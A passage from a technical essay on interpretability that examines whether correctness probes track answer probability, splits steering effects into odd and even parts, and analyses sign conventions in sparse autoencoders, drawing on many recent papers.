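|---|---|---|---|---|
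| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0% | 78.0% | 55.0% | 61.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.4% | 81.0% | 51.7% | 56.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.6% | 69.7% | 45.0% | 53.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.4% | 83.3% | 51.7% | 66.7% |

These probes were trained without correct answers, yet they beat the baseline every time. They likely learned to recognise probable answers, which are usually correct. On ARC-Challenge, they also ranked pairs of answers correctly by probability mass about 80% to 83% of the time. The baseline is fairly easy to beat, though, because it penalises awkward wording as well as wrong content. Choosing the answer with the most probability mass would be a harder baseline.

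Accuracy also depended on the gap in mass between the answers in each training pair. Yu and colleagues trained other probes to rank answers by mass, some on pairs with small gaps and some on pairs with large ones. For Gemma-3-12B on ARC-Challenge, the top-scoring answer was correct 48.4% of the time after training on small gaps and 86.6% after training on large ones.

### A vector for correct answers that favours wrong ones

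Yu and colleagues ran their main steering experiment on Gemma-3-4B. They averaged the difference between the activations for correct and wrong answers, using only questions where the correct answer had more mass. Then they added this vector while the model processed new questions from BBQ and SafetyBench, and measured how much the probability of each answer changed.

Steering with the same vector strengthened the preference that the model already had. The answer that started out more probable gained more, whether it was correct or wrong. For example, if the model begins by giving the wrong answer 60% and the correct one 30%, a vector intended to promote correctness would widen the gap. The experiment used only positive steering strengths, so it does not test whether subtracting the vector would narrow the gap.

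The training questions matter here, as they did in Jayabahu's game. Yu and colleagues built the vector from questions where the correct answer is also the more probable one, so it could represent either correctness or probability. They also built vectors from questions where the two conflict, still subtracting wrong from correct. These pointed nearly the opposite way in a plot of the first two principal components, although two vectors can look opposite there without being opposite in the full space.

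### Probability or correctness

These results may mean that correctness probes have a stable orientation after all, toward whatever the model finds probable. The labels only supply a name for that end, and the name is wrong when the model is wrong. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) provides some independent support. It reports a direction that predicts, before a model starts to answer, whether its answer will be correct. Scores along this direction were also strongly related to whether the model would reply "I don't know", so the direction reflects confidence as well as correctness.

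The multiple-choice results could also come from a direction for what the model treats as correct, rather than one for probability. When a model has to choose the right option, the probability it gives to an option is also its best estimate that the option is correct. On the conflicting questions, that estimate is wrong, so either direction would give the wrong answer a higher score. A direction for what the model treats as correct could also explain the steering result, since strengthening it would promote the answer that the model already treats as correct.

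To tell these readings apart, we need cases where the model gives a high probability to something it has the information to recognise as false. Marks and Tegmark offer a partial test. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, which makes the sentence false. The correlation between truth and text probability was −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated translations. A direction that tracked text probability would keep separating true from false in opposite ways for affirmative and negated statements, but in later layers the two align. This counts against text probability as the explanation, but not against answer mass, because a model asked whether the sentence is true could still give most of the mass to "no".

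Jayabahu's game is a more direct test. The model always lied to the rival, so the false answer was always more probable, yet the probe trained on both kinds of conversation ranked the true values perfectly. A direction can therefore track the truth even when the model strongly prefers the false answer. However, the prompt had stated the secret number, so the probe may have detected a stored copy of it rather than a judgment about truth.

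*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compares truth probes with the models' confidence on the half of the questions where each model was most confident. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, 39% of these confident answers were wrong. For every model, the probes separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence did, by a median of 0.18 or 0.30 in AUROC depending on the type of probe. A probe that only measured confidence could not have done this, but these probes might still have learned something other than truth, such as a style of wording that popular misconceptions share.

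*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) also found that probes trained to predict how much a model's answers vary in meaning failed to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, while probes trained on correctness labels succeeded. This result mainly concerns confidence in the sense of how concentrated the answers are. A model can be consistent and wrong, so the result does not rule out a direction that ranks competing answers by probability mass.

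Together, these experiments make it likely that many correctness probes point toward probable answers, especially when their training data never separates correctness from probability. They don't show that such probes can track only probability.

The study by Yu and colleagues provides less evidence about safety as a value. A BBQ question might describe two people and ask which is bad at mathematics. If the text gives the answer, the unbiased answer is the correct one. SafetyBench likewise asks which of several options is right, so its "safe" answers are correct answers to questions about safety. A model can answer these questions correctly without behaving safely, and a wrong answer may come from ignorance rather than malice.

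A probe for harmful requests, like the one for the lock-picking and well-poisoning prompts, scores a single request and does not compare answers. To extend the hypothesis to that case, researchers could treat "refuse" and "comply" as the two answers, and train one probe on harmful requests that a model usually refuses and another on harmful requests that it usually carries out. If the two probes pointed in opposite directions, their "harmful" end would depend on what the model is likely to do and not on harm.

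## Steering: are the two pushes mirror images?

Steering changes a model's activations, whereas probes only read them, so it gives another way to compare v with −v. A researcher can add v or subtract it at the same strength and measure the effect of each. The sizes of the effects distinguish the two directions if one is larger, but not if, for example, adding v makes replies more cheerful by exactly as much as subtracting it makes them gloomier.

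### Odd and even parts

Suppose that adding αv raises a positivity score by 3 points and subtracting it lowers the score by 1. We can treat each result as the sum of two parts. One part is 2 points and changes sign with the push. The other is 1 point and stays the same, since 1 + 2 = 3 and 1 − 2 = −1. Mathematicians call these the odd part and the even part. If E(α) is the change in the score when the model runs with αv added, then

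odd part = (E(α) − E(−α)) / 2

even part = (E(α) + E(−α)) / 2

For small pushes, E(α) is usually close to aα + bα², where a and b are fixed numbers. The first term is odd and the second is even. Halving α halves the first term but cuts the second to a quarter, so the effect of a small enough push is almost entirely odd. Almost any vector with an effect therefore has mirror-image effects at low strength, whatever it represents, and a real asymmetry has to appear in the even part.

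The sign of the odd part shows which end raises the positivity score, but it depends on the choice to score positivity rather than negativity. The relative strength of the two pushes doesn't depend on that choice. The difference between their squared effects is E(α)² − E(−α)² = 4 × odd part × even part, which in the example is 9 − 1 = 4 × 2 × 1. Scoring negativity instead changes the sign of both parts, so their product stays the same. A line therefore has a stronger end only if neither part is zero. If the effect were entirely even, both pushes would have the same effect. Yu and colleagues used only positive strengths in their steering experiment, so their results can't be split into odd and even parts.

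### Asymmetries that come from the scale

Some asymmetries come from the way researchers measure the output. Suppose a model gives a cheerful answer with probability 0.90, and steering adds 2 to the log-odds of that answer in one direction and subtracts 2 in the other. The log-odds start at about 2.2, so they move to about 4.2 or 0.2, or probabilities of about 0.985 and 0.55. The probability rises by less than 9 percentage points or falls by about 35, although the two pushes are the same size in log-odds.

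| Starting probability | After adding 2 to the log-odds | After subtracting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 88% | 12% |
| 90% | 98.5% | 55% |

When the model starts at 90%, the even part is about −13 percentage points. When it starts at 10%, the even part is +13, and at 50% it is zero. Which end of the direction appears stronger therefore depends on where the model started.

This problem arises in practice, because steering often behaves like a shift in log-odds. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would make various statements that fit a persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. They varied the number of example answers in the prompt and the strength of a steering vector. They then fitted a model in which examples and steering each add their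 own amount to the log-odds of the persona. The fitted model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fitting. However, they chose personas that Llama starts out unlikely to adopt, and at such a low baseline, even a strong push away from the persona can barely change the probability.

Measuring a single word can mislead even more. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses a simplified model in which the steering vector v, scaled by a strength α, is added to the last activation. This multiplies each word's probability by e^(αM), where M measures how strongly v favours that word, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose M is 2 for "superb", 1 for "good", 0 for "okay" and −1 for "bad".

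| Word | α = −5 | α = −2 | No steering | α = 2 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0% | 0% | 1% | 17% | 83% |
| good | 0% | 2% | 30% | 67% | 17% |
| okay | 2% | 26% | 50% | 15% | 0% |
| bad | 98% | 72% | 19% | 1% | 0% |

The probability of "good" rises, then falls as "superb" overtakes it. At a strength of 5, pushing in either direction makes "good" less likely than it is without steering. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that every word's probability has a single peak like this, except for the words that the vector favours most and least. They found the predicted patterns in eleven language models. In the example, however, the log-odds of "good" over "bad" change by exactly 2α, so they are symmetric.

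In a real model, researchers usually steer a middle layer, and the later layers can respond unequally to the two pushes. Measuring the effect in log-odds removes the distortion caused by the probability scale, so an even part that remains deserves more attention.

### Pushing sentiment both ways

Published results often look close to symmetric. For example, *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that if adding a vector made a model easier to trick into giving harmful answers, subtracting it generally made the model harder to trick, and vice versa.

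Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, tested both signs of a difference-in-means vector for sentiment on Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small chat model. Some prompts, such as "What do you love most about your family?", invited a positive reply, and others, such as a request to describe a betrayal, invited a negative one. They measured the win ratio, the share of prompts on which the steered reply scored higher for the target sentiment than the unsteered reply.

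| Vector | Win ratio, positive prompts | Win ratio, negative prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Positive minus negative | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Negative minus positive | 0.21 | 0.72 |

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues take the 0.16 to mean that the first vector suppresses negativity, so a win on a negative prompt must be a more negative reply. On that reading, and ignoring ties, the first vector made replies more positive on 64% of the positive prompts and 84% of the negative ones. The reversed vector made replies more negative on 79% of the positive prompts and 72% of the negative ones. The two pushes therefore worked nearly equally often, averaging 74% for the first vector and about 76% for the reversed one.

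Each push also worked more often on prompts that invited the opposite sentiment. The baseline example suggests why, since a fond description of one's family has little room to become more positive. The study's smaller test set had 25 prompts of each kind, and at that size the gap between 0.64 and 0.72 would be only two prompts. Win ratios also measure how many replies moved, not how far, so the effects of the two pushes could still differ in size.

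### Good news and bad news at different depths

*Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) makes a stronger claim of asymmetry, concluding that language models process bad news in earlier layers than good news. The study used three small chat models: Llama-3.2-1B and the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Each of 100 situations had a good, a bad and a neutral version. In one situation, the speaker had just been accepted by a PhD programme, rejected by it, or sent an email about it.

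Venkatesh ran the neutral version and replaced activations at one layer with those from the good or bad version, a technique called activation patching. Venkatesh then measured the effect on a valence score, the average log-probability of words such as "congratulations" and "wonderful" minus that of words such as "okay", "noted" and "sorry". Patching typically had the largest effect at a layer 53% to 66% of the way through the network for good news and 14% to 27% for bad news.

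If this is right, relabelling can't remove the difference between the two ends, because calling acceptance "bad" and rejection "good" wouldn't change which layers are involved. Venkatesh mentions a mundane explanation: words like "rejected" are distinctive enough for early layers to detect, while good news takes more context to recognise.

The measurement has two weaknesses. Most of the supposedly negative words are neutral, so a low score may reflect a lack of congratulation rather than negativity. The paper also defines the peak as the layer with the maximum change in the score. Bad news should lower the score, so unless Venkatesh ignored the sign when finding the maximum, the method would have picked the layer where bad news lowered the score least. The paper calls the size of the peak a magnitude, which suggests but doesn't confirm that Venkatesh ignored the sign.

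The steering results in the same study are easier to interpret. Venkatesh took the average difference between good news and neutral news at the good-news layer, scaled it to length ten, and added or subtracted it on 50 neutral prompts, such as one about borrowing a library book.

| Model | Score rose when adding the vector | Score fell when subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100% of prompts | 70% |
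| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 92% | 84% |

In the Llama model, adding the vector raised the score on every prompt, but subtracting it did not lower the score on 30% of them. For those prompts, the even part must have been at least as large as the odd part. By the same reasoning, this is true of at least 18% of prompts for the smaller Qwen model and 8% for the larger one. The probability scale can't explain this, because the score is a difference between log-probabilities.

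The even part is real, but it may have little to do with valence. Any strong disturbance might make "wonderful" more likely relative to "noted" in a model that was about to give a dull reply. Steering with random vectors of the same length would test this. If they also raised the score, the even part would reflect how the model responds to disturbance in general.

Venkatesh also built a separate bad-news vector from the early layers. It had a strong effect in the Llama model and a weaker, flatter one in the two Qwen models. Subtracting the good-news vector is therefore not a reliable substitute for adding a bad-news vector, at least when each acts at its own layer.

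### When strong pushes stop working

Mathematical concepts are a useful comparison because they have exact definitions. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics*, built vectors for concepts such as groups and metric spaces by averaging activations on texts about each concept and subtracting the average over all concepts. The steering tests used two reasoning models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. In one test, a model continued a text about a specific structure, such as an abelian group, while Gangloff added or subtracted the vector for a more general structure, such as a group.

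To measure the effect, Gangloff fed the finished text back through the unsteered model and recorded how far the resulting activation lay along the concept's vector. This measurement followed the push only within a narrow range of strengths, which in the larger model was 0.15 to 0.55 times the typical length of an activation. Weaker pushes had no clear effect, and stronger ones made the text incoherent.

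At a strength of 0.36, adding the vector raised the larger model's readout by 0.20 standard deviations and subtracting it lowered the readout by 0.29. The odd part, which changes sign with the vector, is about 0.25, and the even part, which doesn't, is about −0.05, so the pushes were close to mirror images. In the smaller model, adding the vector changed the readout by only +0.05, compared with −0.20 for subtracting it. A text about abelian groups, for example, is already about groups, so there is more of the concept to remove than to add. On simple questions unrelated to the concept, such as how many seconds there are in a week, adding the vector raised the smaller model's readout by 0.13 instead of 0.05.

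By another measure, adding the vector looks stronger than subtracting it, which reverses the comparison. In the smaller model, the name of the general concept appeared 0.51 times per 100 words without steering. At the same strength of 0.36, adding the vector raised this to 0.69 and subtracting it lowered it to 0.43. Any claim that one push has more effect than the other therefore needs a stated measure, and ideally should hold for several.

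At strengths of 1.3 and above, subtracting the vector raised the concept's readout by 28 to 209 standard deviations, while adding it changed the readout by −12 to +3. The even part was therefore at least 8, and the odd part, which is usually positive, was −12.5 or lower.

Subtracting "group" at a strength of 1.3 raised that concept's readout, but this doesn't show that the model was writing about groups. Subtraction also raised the readouts of other concepts, and the steered concept ranked only between 62nd and 68th of 136. The model's text broke down differently in the two directions, turning into stray punctuation when the vector was subtracted and filling with repeated connecting words when it was added.

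### Vectors that detect a concept and suppress it

Even at moderate strengths, the odd part can have the opposite sign from the one the labels suggest. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) computed differences in means for individual attention heads. Texts with a concept reliably scored higher on some of these vectors, yet adding those vectors made the model express the concept less, and subtracting them made it express the concept more. They found such inverted vectors in three models and across five concepts, including one for myopia in Olmo 3 7B.

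A thermostat works similarly. Its sensor gives high readings in warm rooms, but holding a match to the sensor turns the heating off and makes the room colder. Some attention heads may likewise feed a part of the network that counteracts what they detect. Torop and colleagues found that adding an inverted vector made later heads respond as if the concept were absent, while adding an ordinary vector made them respond as if it were present. They don't claim to have found a counteracting mechanism.

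From this response, they could also predict, without generating any text, which vectors needed a change of sign. They applied the correction to a standard method that steers the heads best at detecting a concept, and results improved in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%.

Inverted vectors show that a line can have two conflicting orientations, one based on what activations along it indicate and the other on what changing them does. With an inverted vector for myopia, myopic texts lie toward one end of the line, but steering toward that end makes the model less myopic. A researcher who refers to "the myopic end" therefore has to specify whether it is the end where myopic texts lie or the end that makes the model myopic. Swapping the labels doesn't remove the conflict, because it reverses both the vector and the behavior that counts as success.

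Averages can also hide reversals on individual inputs. Torop and colleagues cite earlier work in which vectors that worked as intended on most inputs had the opposite effect on 3% to 50% of examples, depending on the model, dataset and layer.

### What non-identifiability leaves open

Whenever we compare v with −v, we assume that the line they lie on is worth studying. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that steering vectors are "fundamentally non-identifiable", meaning that we can't tell from a model's behaviour which vector is the right one.

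The proof uses a first-order approximation, in which a small push αv changes the scores for possible next words by αJv. Here J is a table of how strongly each score responds to each number in the activation. If v₀ is one of the directions without effect described earlier, then Jv₀ = 0, so J(v + v₀) = Jv, even though v and v + v₀ usually lie on different lines.

The argument doesn't extend to the sign of v, because J(−v) = −Jv, so reversing v reverses every first-order change in the scores. Jv and J(−v) can be equal only if v has no first-order effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath count v and cv as the same direction for any nonzero c, including −1. That is reasonable when a researcher can reverse α to compensate, but their theorem therefore can't show whether the two ends of a direction differ.

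Steering vectors with the same effect can have a negative cosine. Suppose the output depends only on the first of two numbers in an activation. Adding either (1, 3) or (1, −3) raises that number by 1, although the cosine between the two vectors is −0.8. Adding the reverse of the first vector, (−1, −3), lowers it by 1. A negative cosine between two steering vectors therefore doesn't prove that they push the output in opposite directions.

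The amount of freedom in real models is less certain. Venkatesh and Kurapath used the variation in activations across 200 prompts to estimate how many directions have no effect. But activations from 200 prompts can vary along at most 199 independent directions. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, the method would therefore classify at least 95% of directions as having no effect, even if later layers responded strongly to all of them.

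They also added random perpendicular vectors to v and found little change in the traits of the resulting texts. The random vectors had length one, while v kept its original length. If v were ten units long, adding one of these vectors would turn it by only about 6°.

In another test, Venkatesh and Kurapath made the perpendicular vector as long as v and measured the change in the next-word scores. For truthfulness in Qwen2.5-3B, steering with v moved the scores a distance of 113, and adding the perpendicular vector moved them another 118. They emphasise that this second distance was only 0.71 times the distance between steering with v and steering with a random vector, but we would expect about that ratio if every direction had an effect. If v and the random vector each move the scores by about 115 in unrelated directions, the two results are about 163 apart by Pythagoras's theorem, and 115/163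 is 0.71.

Other work supports the more modest claim that different vectors can steer about equally well. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, trained vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat using seven prompt styles. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in distinct directions but performed similarly overall. But Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, argue from tests on 100 concepts that the part of a vector perpendicular to the ideal direction can help or hinder steering, depending on the input. We therefore can't safely assume that most perpendicular changes are harmless, although some are.

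### Two sentiment vectors with a cosine of −0.54

The two sentiment vectors for Llama-3.1-8B mentioned earlier are a difference in means and a first principal component. Venkatesh and Kurapath say the vectors point in nearly opposite directions but have equivalent effects. If so, reversing most of a vector would barely change its effect.

However, the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and the paper gives no rule for choosing it. The same analysis could have returned the opposite vector, which would have made the cosine +0.54 and the angle 57° instead of 123°. Describing the two vectors as nearly opposite therefore depends on which sign the analysis happened to return.

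The lengths of the vectors also matter. Software usually returns principal components with length one, while the length of a difference in means depends on the data. The paper doesn't report rescaling either vector to match the other, so the same steering strength may have produced a much weaker push with the principal component.

The reported gap of 0.19 standard deviations is between two sets of steered texts, with no unsteered texts for comparison. The gap would be the same if the vectors had opposite effects, with one raising sentiment by 0.10 standard deviations and the other lowering it by 0.09. The difference-in-means vector changed the model's next-word scores considerably, but that doesn't show that it changed the sentiment of the texts.

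Two more sets of texts would help settle the question, one without steering and one with the principal component reversed. If both original vectors raised sentiment above the unsteered level by similar amounts and the reversed component lowered it, the two vectors would have a similar effect despite their negative cosine similarity, but the component's sign would still matter. If all four sets had similar scores, then most likely neither vector affected sentiment much at that strength.

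## Sparse autoencoders: one axis or two features

Researchers who use a difference in means or a principal component first find a line and then settle its sign. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) appears to remove the second step. In the usual design, the weight on a dictionary vector is never negative, so training produces a ray, which has a fixed sign, without using labels. Whether that ray reflects the model depends on how training produces it.

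### Encoder, decoder and penalty

An SAE's dictionary consists of entries, which researchers often call features or latents. For each entry, the encoder computes a score u = w · x + b from the activation x, where the vector w and the number b belong to that entry. A rule then converts the score into a strength z, which is zero for most entries on any one token. The decoder multiplies each entry's dictionary vector d by its strength, adds up the results and adds a fixed offset c:

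x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts w, b, d and c to bring the rebuilt activation x̂ close to x. The basic design also adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths, which keeps most of them at zero. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) explains why designers fix the length of every d at one. Without that limit, training could reduce the penalty without changing x̂ by halving a strength and doubling its vector.

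Three rules are common. The last column applies each of them to entries with scores of 2, 0.3 and −3.

| Rule | What it keeps | Strengths |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | every positive score | 2, 0.3, 0 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1 | every score of at least 1 | 2, 0, 0 |
| TopK, k = 1 | the highest score, if it is positive | 2, 0, 0 |

*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) shows that each rule solves an optimisation problem, finding the strengths closest to the scores given a penalty or limit on being active and a ban on negative values. For JumpReLU, keeping a score u adds a fixed penalty λ, and dropping it adds a penalty of u²/2. Suppose λ = 0.5. Dropping a score of 0.3 adds 0.045, so the rule drops it. Dropping a score of 2 adds 2, so the rule keeps it. Dropping a score of −3 adds 4.5, so the rule would keep it too if negative values were allowed. The ban sets its strength to zero instead, which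 shows that banning negative values is a separate choice from sparsity.

Because an SAE's activations can't be negative, each feature defines a ray rather than a line. In independent component analysis, an analyst can always replace a source z and its mixing-matrix column d with their negatives, because zd = (−z)(−d). An SAE that uses d with a strength of 2 can't switch to −d, because that would require a strength of −2.

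### One sentiment scale, two entries

A layer might store sentiment as a single number along a vector d, with −1 for negative texts, 0 for neutral ones and 1 for positive ones. A dictionary needs one entry for this if it allows negative strengths, but two if strengths must be non-negative and the offset is zero.

| Text | Activation | Signed dictionary: strength of d | Non-negative dictionary: strength of d | Non-negative dictionary: strength of −d |
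|---|---|---|---|---|
| negative | −d | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| positive | d | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In this model, the "good" and "bad" features in the second dictionary are two halves of one axis. Someone browsing the dictionary might take them for two concepts, because each has its own example texts.

A non-negative dictionary can rebuild all three activations with one entry if it moves the offset to −d and uses strengths of 0, 1 and 2. But this incurs a much larger sparsity penalty when most texts are neutral. If 80% are neutral and 10% lie at each end, the average strength is 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1, compared with 0.2 for two opposite entries.

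Dorrell worked out the general answer for data on a single line. When the reconstruction is nearly perfect, the average total strength equals the average distance from the offset, which is smallest when the offset is the median. If more than half the texts share the lowest value, that value is the median, all other values lie on one side of it, and one entry is enough. If the values are spread more evenly, the best dictionary has two entries that point in opposite directions, and a third would not help.

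Real dictionaries contain such pairs. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied entries that are active on more than 10% of tokens in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. Most of the entries active on over 30% had a partner whose encoder and decoder vectors both pointed nearly the opposite way. They then removed the space spanned by the frequent entries from Gemma's activations and trained a new SAE, which learned far fewer frequent entries. Removing the space spanned by an equal number of rarer entries did not have this effect. The frequently used directions are therefore present in the model's own activations. The split of one line into two entries comes from the rule against negative strengths, since Dorrell reports that the pairs disappear when negative strengths are allowed.

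One pair in Gemma closely tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token, which is naturally a single scale. Other pairs have ends that are easy to tell apart within one document, but what each end stands for changes between documents. In one document, one entry of a pair was active on facts about casinos and its opposite on a search for a buyer. In another, the same two entries were active on healthcare and a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered Gemma toward each end and asked a second model which end the new text matched. The second model was unsure 4% of the time when it saw examples from the same document, and 71% of the time when the examples came from elsewhere.

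A dictionary can also miss one end of an axis. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested SAEs on features known in advance, some of which pointed in opposite directions. In one SAE, a single entry lay along the line shared by two opposite features. Its cosine with the second feature was −0.9997, a near-perfect match if the sign is ignored. But the entry was never active when that feature was present, and removing it had no specific effect on the feature. Across two SAEs, every feature that seemed to have been found but had no causal effect belonged to an opposite pair like this.

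### Moving the offset reverses the sign

The ban on negative strengths does not settle the sign by itself. For a concept that is either present (z = 1) or absent (z = 0),

c + zd = (c + d) + (1 − z)(−d).

The right-hand side reconstructs exactly the same activations using a new offset, the opposite vector and a strength of 1 − z, which is also never negative.

In the four-prompt example, the harmless prompts averaged (1, 0) and the harmful ones (5, 2). If every text sat at one of these two points, an SAE could start from (1, 0) and have a "harmful" entry that adds (4, 2). It could equally start from (5, 2) and have a "harmless" entry that adds (−4, −2). Scaling the vectors to length one wouldn't favour either version, because it would multiply the strengths by about 4.5 in both.

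The sparsity penalty favours the version whose entry is active less often. If 10% of the texts are harmful, the "harmful" entry has an average strength of 0.1 and the "harmless" entry 0.9, so the "harmful" entry incurs a lower penalty. If 90% are harmful, the "harmless" entry does, and at 50% they tie. TopK has no such penalty, but it allows only k active entries per token, and an entry that is active nine times as often takes up nine times as many of those places. Dorrell points out that the theory fits an observation by Sun and colleagues, whose frequent entries were never active on more than half of the tokens.

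For on-off concepts, an SAE therefore has a feature for the rarer end, as under the skewness rule, and which end is rarer depends on the mix of texts. An SAE trained on ordinary web pages would tend to have a feature for harmful text, while one trained on attacks on chatbots could have one for harmless text.

### Allowing negative strengths

Zhu and colleagues propose letting SAE features take negative values. Their rule, AbsTopK, keeps the k scores farthest from zero, together with their signs. For scores of 2, 0.3 and −3 and k = 1, it returns 0, 0 and −3. They trained SAEs with AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B, at two layers of each model.

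The AbsTopK paper's main example of a two-sided feature comes from sentences that differ only in the word "man" or "woman". One entry had a positive strength at "man" and a negative one at "woman". Which word gets the positive sign is arbitrary, because reversing the signs of the entry's w, b and d reverses the sign of its strength but leaves its magnitude and its contribution to x̂ unchanged. Since AbsTopK allows negative strengths, an entry's sign is again a convention, as it is in independent component analysis.

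One of the benchmark tasks starts with a classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses, so it confuses profession with gender. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the classifier achieves after the SAE entries related to gender are removed. AbsTopK scored highest at all eight model layers. At one layer of Qwen3-4B, for example, it scored 0.35, compared with 0.28 for JumpReLU and 0.26 for TopK. It also scored highest at six of the eight layers in a test of how well a few entries identify topics such as sentiment or profession.

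Zhu and colleagues also steered models to be safer. The table gives scores on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A higher HarmBench score here means safer replies.

| Steering method | Qwen3-4B, HarmBench | Qwen3-4B, MMLU | Gemma 2 2B, HarmBench | Gemma 2 2B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 17.0 | 77.3 | 19.0 | 52.2 |
| JumpReLU entry | 79.1 | 75.0 | 69.8 | 48.2 |
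| TopK entry | 78.2 | 75.2 | 70.2 | 48.5 |
| AbsTopK entry | 81.3 | 75.9 | 71.7 | 51.0 |
| difference in means | 80.6 | 75.8 | 72.0 | 50.8 |

AbsTopK did slightly better than the other SAEs and about as well as a difference in means, which needs labels. The experiment steered only toward safety, so it can't show whether the opposite sign of the same entry represented danger.

The comparison also gives AbsTopK an advantage, because an entry that can be positive or negative can replace two ordinary ones. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes this as doubling the dictionary's capacity without adding parameters. In the paper's tests, AbsTopK reconstructed synthetic data with 30% to 40% less error than TopK, but it did worse than TopK on real activations from a language model and a vision model. Its dictionaries were more stable than TopK's in both cases.

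### Do the two signs mean opposite things?

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) describes a second design, which gives a more direct test. Each entry has an upper and a lower threshold. A score above the upper threshold produces a positive strength, a score below the lower one produces a negative strength, and a score between them produces a strength of zero. Unlike in AbsTopK, the number of active entries can vary from token to token. The design builds on the gated SAE, which allows only non-negative strengths and computes whether an entry is active separately from how strong it is.

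If every feature had an exact opposite, a signed dictionary could be half the size of a non-negative one. Wieciech and colleagues compared a sign-aware SAE with 16,384 entries and a gated SAE with 32,768, on activations from three places in the middle of Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. With about 64 active entries per token, the smaller SAE explained between 0.8 percentage points less and 2.2 percentage points more of the variance than the larger one.

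This is weaker evidence for opposite pairs than it seems. At one of the six sites, 74% of the gated SAE's entries were never active, which left it only about 8,600 working entries. When both SAEs had 16,384 entries, the sign-aware one explained 1.3 to 1.7 points more variance at the two feed-forward output sites. In the residual stream, where researchers usually look for value-related directions, the difference was 0.2 points or less.

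To compare what the two signs mean, Wieciech and colleagues sampled 150 entries that were active with both signs and collected text passages for each sign. Two language models, which weren't told which SAE the passages came from, described each set and judged how the two sets were related. The researchers repeated this for AbsTopK entries, for nearly opposite pairs of entries in the gated SAE, and for sets paired at random.

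| Sets of passages compared | Judged unrelated |
|---|---|
| two signs of one sign-aware entry | 64% |
| two signs of one AbsTopK entry | 59% |
| two nearly opposite gated entries | 63% |
| random pairs | 65% |

The judges agreed on a clear opposition for only 2 of 135 sign-aware entries, or 1.5%. One of these had concrete, countable nouns at one end and abstract plurals at the other. A more typical entry had passages about an education campaign group at one end and media companies owned by Rupert Murdoch at the other. The test could have missed some oppositions. When the judges compared two halves of the passages for a single sign, they recognised a relation only 75% of the time, and they could make at least partial sense of both signs for only 36% of the entries. Even so, the result for the gated pairs suggests that two entries with nearly opposite vectors need not have opposite meanings,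 so a "good" entry and a "bad" entry that point in opposite directions would still need testing.

In steering, however, the two signs of an entry had largely opposite effects. Wieciech and colleagues set each entry to a strongly positive and a strongly negative strength and recorded how the log-probability of every possible next token changed. Their score is 1 if the two sets of changes are exact opposites and −1 if they match. Sign-aware entries averaged 0.83, while random pushes of the same size scored between −0.35 and −0.49.

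These findings are compatible because the two signs of an entry can have opposite effects without having opposite meanings. For example, one push can make "school" more likely and the other make it less likely, even though the texts at the two ends are about schools and Murdoch, which aren't opposites. For most of these entries, the texts at the two ends weren't opposites either. Opposite effects still aren't automatic, since random pushes in opposite directions changed the output in somewhat similar ways.

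### Concepts without an opposite

Sentiment has two poles with a neutral point between them, but many of the best-known SAE features are one-sided, such as those that respond to the Golden Gate Bridge or to Hebrew script. The bridge has no opposite, so a strength of zero fully describes a text that doesn't mention it. Concepts like these don't need the negative strengths that SAEs rule out.

Sign-aware SAEs also learn one-sided entries. One entry in SmolLM3-3B responds to dialogue from Pokémon games with negative strength. As with the components that Liu and Han found, the sign is arbitrary, but the entry is clearly active on only one side.

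A signed dictionary can also put two unrelated one-sided concepts on one line. For example, if one feature is at (1, 0), another is at (0, 1), and they never occur together, a signed entry along (0.71, −0.71) can serve both. It reconstructs the first as (0.5, −0.5) and the second as (−0.5, 0.5), losing half of the squared length each time. In the general formula from Wieciech and colleagues, two features with a cosine of k, where k is zero or negative, lose a fraction (1 + k)/2 of their squared length by sharing an entry, so exact opposites lose nothing. Training a small dictionary may still produce shared entries for features that aren't opposites, because the alternative is to leave one of them out. The training objective doesn't depend on meaning, so the same applies whether the features are good and bad or schools and Murdoch.

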